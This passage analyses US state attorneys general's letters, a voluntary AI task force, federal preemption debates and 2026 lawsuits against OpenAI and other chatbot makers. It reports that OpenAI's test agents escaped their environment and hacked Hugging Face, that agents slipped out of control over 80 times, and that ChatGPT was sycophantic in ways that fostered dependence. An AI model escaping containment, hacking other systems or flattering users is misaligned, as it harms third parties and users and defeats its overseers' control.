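Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 that created a federal AI Litigation Task Force to challenge the state laws it considers most onerous. It is unrelated to Jackson and Brown's task force. The order exempts child safety laws, Inside Investigator reported. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, although Congress could.

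In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress were discussing a deal to preempt some state AI laws in return for support for child online safety legislation, but there was no bill text yet, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Both the executive order and the proposed deal treated child safety as a special case. Attorneys general had written about children more than any other AI subject, so their letters may have helped make child safety laws politically difficult to attack. But an exception for children would not protect the laws on rent-setting or election deepfakes that the attorneys general had also defended.

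### The September 2026 request for federal regulation

By September 2026, some attorneys general were asking Congress to do much more than avoid interfering with the states. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. A group of 26 attorneys general led by James called for binding federal rules on the most advanced systems in a letter dated September 23. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their main requests.

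The attorneys general wanted AI safety experts to lead federal oversight of testing and to measure models against consistent benchmarks, which would stop developers from choosing only tests their models were likely to pass. They also wanted the government to investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. At present, the company involved usually investigates itself, and the letter accused OpenAI of playing down the July breach. They also asked for safety officials free from pressure to maximize profit, and for international cooperation to slow AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

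The attorneys general also insisted that a federal law leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal protections. State attorneys general already enforce COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. A federal statute would then set a minimum that states could exceed. For example, a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

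The officials wrote that AI developers might be able to prevent these harms on their own, but that "their incentives make it unlikely" they would do so quickly or effectively enough (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (Eastwood, 2026) confirmed that Jackson signed the letter, even though he co-leads a task force whose safeguards would be voluntary. Derek Brown of Utah did not sign. The "AG Brown" in the title of the Washington State Attorney General's *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans* is Nick Brown of Washington.

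The coalition called itself bipartisan, but Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican among the 24 state attorneys general who signed. The earlier letters had much broader support:

| Letter | Recipients | All signatories | Republican state attorneys general | Jackson | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, chatbots and children | 13 companies | 44 | 24 | Led | Signed |
| November 2025, against preemption | Congress | 36 | 11 | Led | Led |
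| December 2025, sycophantic and delusional outputs | 13 companies | 42 | 21 | Did not sign | Signed |
| September 2026, federal regulation | Congress | 26 | 1 | Signed | Did not sign |

Republicans were more willing to warn companies than to ask Congress for regulation. In November 2025, eleven of them signed a letter opposing a ban that their own party's president wanted, but they were defending the states' authority, a traditional Republican cause. The September letter asked for new federal powers, which the Trump administration had rejected. Brown and other Republicans had, however, responded to the Hugging Face breach in August by joining Iowa's letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain tests. Only Oklahoma signed both that letter and the one to Congress.

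### Cooperation as a substitute for legislation

Voluntary safeguards could make legislation less likely. A company could tell lawmakers that it is already working with attorneys general of both parties, and a lawmaker who does not want to vote on a difficult bill could say that the problem is being handled. This could happen even if the safeguards did not work or did not exist, because the announcement of a task force might be enough. The companies would then have avoided binding rules while giving up very little.

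The task force's founders led the November 2025 letter less than two weeks after the launch, which suggests they were not trying to avoid legislation. Jackson said then that Congress could not "fail to create real safeguards and then block the states" from acting, and his office mentioned the task force in the same announcement. He presented it as part of the states' response to AI and did not suggest that it made state laws unnecessary.

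The reply is stronger for Jackson than for Brown. Both opposed preemption, but only Jackson signed the detailed request for federal rules in 2026. Brown may prefer state legislation or may have objected to part of the text, so the missing signature does not show that he opposes all federal regulation. Opposing preemption also does not imply support for a particular law, because a state that is free to regulate can still choose not to.

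The letters show what the attorneys general asked for, but not how others use the task force. A company can still cite it in a private meeting with a lawmaker, whatever Jackson has signed. That risk is plausible, but the criticism would be much stronger with an example of a company or lawmaker using the task force as a reason to reject a bill.

Washington State's experience suggests the risk is avoidable, since lawmakers there passed new AI laws even though a Microsoft employee sat on the state's task force. But the legislature created that task force, and Jackson and Brown's task force has no such link to lawmakers.

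## Investigations and lawsuits against AI developers in 2026

The 2025 letters carried no penalties, but the first lawsuit came within weeks. During 2026, attorneys general from at least twelve states sued chatbot developers, and eleven of them sued OpenAI. As of early December, none of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a trial or a settlement, so the courts have not yet tested most of the accusations.

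### The first suits and the June subpoena

In January 2026, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots, over harms to children. Moore calls it the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot company. Texas was still investigating, as it had been since 2025, whether Meta and Character.AI marketed chatbots as mental health tools in ways that could reach children and vulnerable people. Also in January, California opened an investigation of xAI after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of women and girls, and demanded that the company stop the practice immediately.

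On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). He also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

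Florida's complaint against OpenAI has ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). They include deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which can make a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller wasn't careless. Using several legal theories protects the state if one fails. For example, a judge might decide that a chatbot's words are not a "product", which would weaken the strict liability claim but not the claim that OpenAI misled people about safety. Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and disgorgement, which means giving up the profits from the alleged misconduct.

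OpenAI replied that its products have protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that estimates a user's age. When the tool is unsure, the user gets the more protective version, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Uthmeier has also announced a criminal investigation of the company.

On June 12, a coalition led by Letitia James of New York served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), it covers advertising, user retention, health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and sycophancy. Asking about these topics together could help the states find out whether OpenAI knew that flattering replies kept people using ChatGPT longer, and whether it profited from it. The investigation has not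 produced a public result.

### The August letter

The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted the next joint action. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

Brenna Bird of Iowa and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman on August 3, arguing that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct.

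Their request that OpenAI halt its hacking tests until it could run them responsibly was not binding. The demand to preserve records had more force, because a judge can sanction a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

Three weeks later, Alabama followed the letter with a formal investigation. Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents to determine whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida, which also signed the letter, was already suing OpenAI, and six more of the fifteen signatories sued in October.

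### Eight suits on one day

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All eight accused the company of breaking consumer-protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safer than it is.

Iowa had been preparing for months. On April 29, Bird's office asked a state council for permission to hire a private law firm for an investigation and possible lawsuit, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026). Her deputy said that the claims were novel, no court had yet decided such a case, and the work would take extensive resources. The firm would work for a contingent fee, which would depend on what the state recovered. This arrangement lets a state investigate and sue a large company without first finding millions of dollars or joining a coalition, but it also gives the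 firm a reason to put money ahead of changes to the product.

The states could have filed one joint case, as 33 of them did against Meta in 2023. Bird said that suing separately let each attorney general use their own state's consumer fraud law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted parents from his state on the jury that decides what harm the company did there.

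A case based only on state law is also harder for OpenAI to move to federal court, and a defeat in Idaho would not end the case in Montana. Having to defend itself before eight judges at once puts pressure on OpenAI to settle with every state. Separate cases are somewhat less efficient for the states because each has to prove its own, and the judges may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

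OpenAI said that it already had safety protections for children and would keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. The company added that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures count against the suggestion that most teenagers are hooked on ChatGPT, but not against the states' more serious claim, which concerns the smaller number who talk to it for hours or while thinking about suicide.

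### What the states allege

Arizona's complaint is a good guide to the others. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, sorts its allegations into five groups:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings.
- It hid its use of "dark patterns", or manipulative design, such as human-like behavior and sycophancy that make users dependent.
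- It unfairly released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The claims about false statements are probably the easiest to prove, because Arizona can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew. The claim about dependence is harder. Arizona has to show that OpenAI used flattery or human-like behavior to keep people talking, but a friendly tone can also make a chatbot easier to use. Arizona also says that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. Chat logs could show how often that happens.

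The hacking claim is the hardest to fit under consumer-protection law, because the agents broke into another company's computers and most ChatGPT users lost nothing. Arizona can argue that customers relied on OpenAI's security assurances when they chose the product, but OpenAI can reply that few people pick a chatbot because of how its developer tests unreleased models.

Some other states added claims under their own laws. Arkansas accuses OpenAI of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and of violating a state law on the online privacy of children and teenagers. Montana relies partly on its privacy law, which restricts design features that prolong a minor's use without consent. The state says OpenAI collected minors' data and people's precise locations without permission. Iowa highlights harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties, and cites events that OpenAI held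 for older adults.

These differences support Bird's explanation for filing separately, since a single complaint might have dropped claims that only one state could bring. The states' evidence differs much less than their claims, because for now they share a limited set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts, according to Zweifel-Keegan. If their cases survive OpenAI's attempts to have them dismissed, they may get internal documents from the company, as other states did from Meta.

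### California and Oregon

California Attorney General Rob Bonta tried talking to OpenAI before he sued the company on November 16, 2026. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Sam Altman and by the company's response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A year later he was investigating the Hugging Face incident and had served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

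Bonta's suit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger to the community. The public-nuisance claim suits the incident better than consumer-protection law alone, because the people at risk may never have used ChatGPT. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. California courts accepted it against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson that depended on it.

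OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, and Bonta says the company refused to give him the details. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the state's subpoena power has been less useful than it appears, and a lawsuit may be the only way to get the documents.

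OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also complained that Bonta had singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about fairness, since other labs have had security incidents too. But those incidents don't make OpenAI's conduct lawful, and Bonta can still sue the other labs.

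Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI the next day for $2.035 billion. He accused the company of knowing that ChatGPT harms children and lying to parents about its safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). The suit relies on Oregon's consumer-protection law and also seeks court-ordered safety improvements, according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues OpenAI for $2 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had answered similar accusations in October by pointing to its existing protections for children.

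### Limits on testing and new models

Several states want courts to restrict how OpenAI develops or tests its models. In late September, Florida asked its court to bar OpenAI from developing new models, according to a Reuters report that Zweifel-Keegan links to. He writes that the October plaintiffs are seeking penalties, the deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Oregon's demands concern ChatGPT's safety for children.

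Florida's request would have the largest effect and is probably the hardest to win. OpenAI develops its models for users everywhere, so a Florida county court would in effect decide what people in other states and countries can use. A judge may prefer a narrower order, such as stricter age checks, that deals with the harm to Floridians.

Developers test whether a model can hack so that they know how dangerous it is before they release it. An order to halt this testing could prevent another escape but leave OpenAI knowing less about its own models. An order that allowed testing once OpenAI had better isolation and monitoring would avoid much of this problem, and it is closer to what the fifteen states asked for in August.

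### Party lines

Both parties have taken OpenAI to court, but mostly in separate groups:

| 2026 action | Main subject | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Kentucky's suit | Children | 1 | 0 |
| June, Florida's suit | Children and public safety | 1 | 0 |
| June, New York-led subpoena | Data, advertising, minors and sycophancy | Not public | James; others not public |
| August, Iowa-led letter | Hugging Face | 15 | 0 |
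| October, eight suits | Children, deception and testing | 7 | 1 |
| November, California's suit | Hugging Face and other incidents | 0 | 1 |
| November, Oregon's suit | Children | 0 | 1 |

The October plaintiffs were a bipartisan group, as Bird said, but Kris Mayes of Arizona was the only Democrat. The four attorneys general who announced the suits at the Iowa Capitol were all Republicans.

The parties do not seem to disagree much about what OpenAI did wrong. Republicans in Iowa and Democrats in Oregon both say it misled parents, and California's complaint about the Hugging Face incident overlaps with the August letter that only Republicans signed. Attorneys general are divided more over whom they work with. Signing a letter about protecting children requires little of them, and many from both parties signed the letters of August and December 2025. To sue together, they must agree on claims,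 lawyers, money and who gets the credit.

The November elections, in which Mayes was a candidate, may also have mattered. The October suits came about three weeks before them, when an attorney general has little reason to share an announcement with the other party. But Iowa's request to hire lawyers in April shows that the suits were more than a late campaign idea.

Bipartisan coordination on AI may still go beyond sending letters. The Meta investigation ran for about two years before 42 attorneys general from both parties sued. James's coalition may include Republicans, and the separate groups could still negotiate with OpenAI together, as states that sued Meta separately eventually did with Meta.

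### Cooperation as a substitute for enforcement

Eleven states have sued OpenAI since it joined the AI Task Force, so cooperation has not replaced enforcement across the country. The narrower criticism that the two states leading the task force may be lenient with its members is harder to dismiss.

Neither North Carolina nor Utah is among the eleven. Either may have joined the June investigation, since news reports name only New York as a member, or may be running its own confidential investigation. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, before the task force existed, partly over Snapchat's My AI chatbot. Snap was not among the companies that later joined the task force.

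Brown has at least criticized OpenAI publicly, in the letters of December 2025 and August 2026. Jackson signed neither, but no Democrat signed the August letter, so his absence from it is weak evidence about the task force.

Most other states have not sued OpenAI either. If two of the 50 states were picked at random, the chance that neither was among the eleven would be about 60 percent. States do not decide at random, but the calculation shows how weak the evidence is. An office may also not sue because it lacks staff, doubts that its law covers chatbots, or prefers to wait for the outcome of Florida's case. Kentucky, which has no known role in the task force, sued Character Technologies but not OpenAI.

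An internal email or memo showing that officials in either office dropped or delayed a case to protect the task force would be better evidence, and close to proof. If North Carolina and Utah repeatedly sued chatbot companies outside the task force over conduct that they tolerated from OpenAI or Microsoft, cooperation would be a plausible explanation. It would also be plausible if their enforcement clearly fell after November 2025 compared with states that have similar laws, staff and numbers of complaints.

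The effect of friendly contact is hard to judge even when much of the story is public, as in California. Bonta spoke warmly of OpenAI's response on child safety and sued the company 14 months later, which suggests that good relations did not keep him from taking legal action. But his lawsuit is about cyberattacks. He may have held back on child safety because OpenAI had improved, because he was still gathering evidence, or because the company had persuaded him to give it more time.
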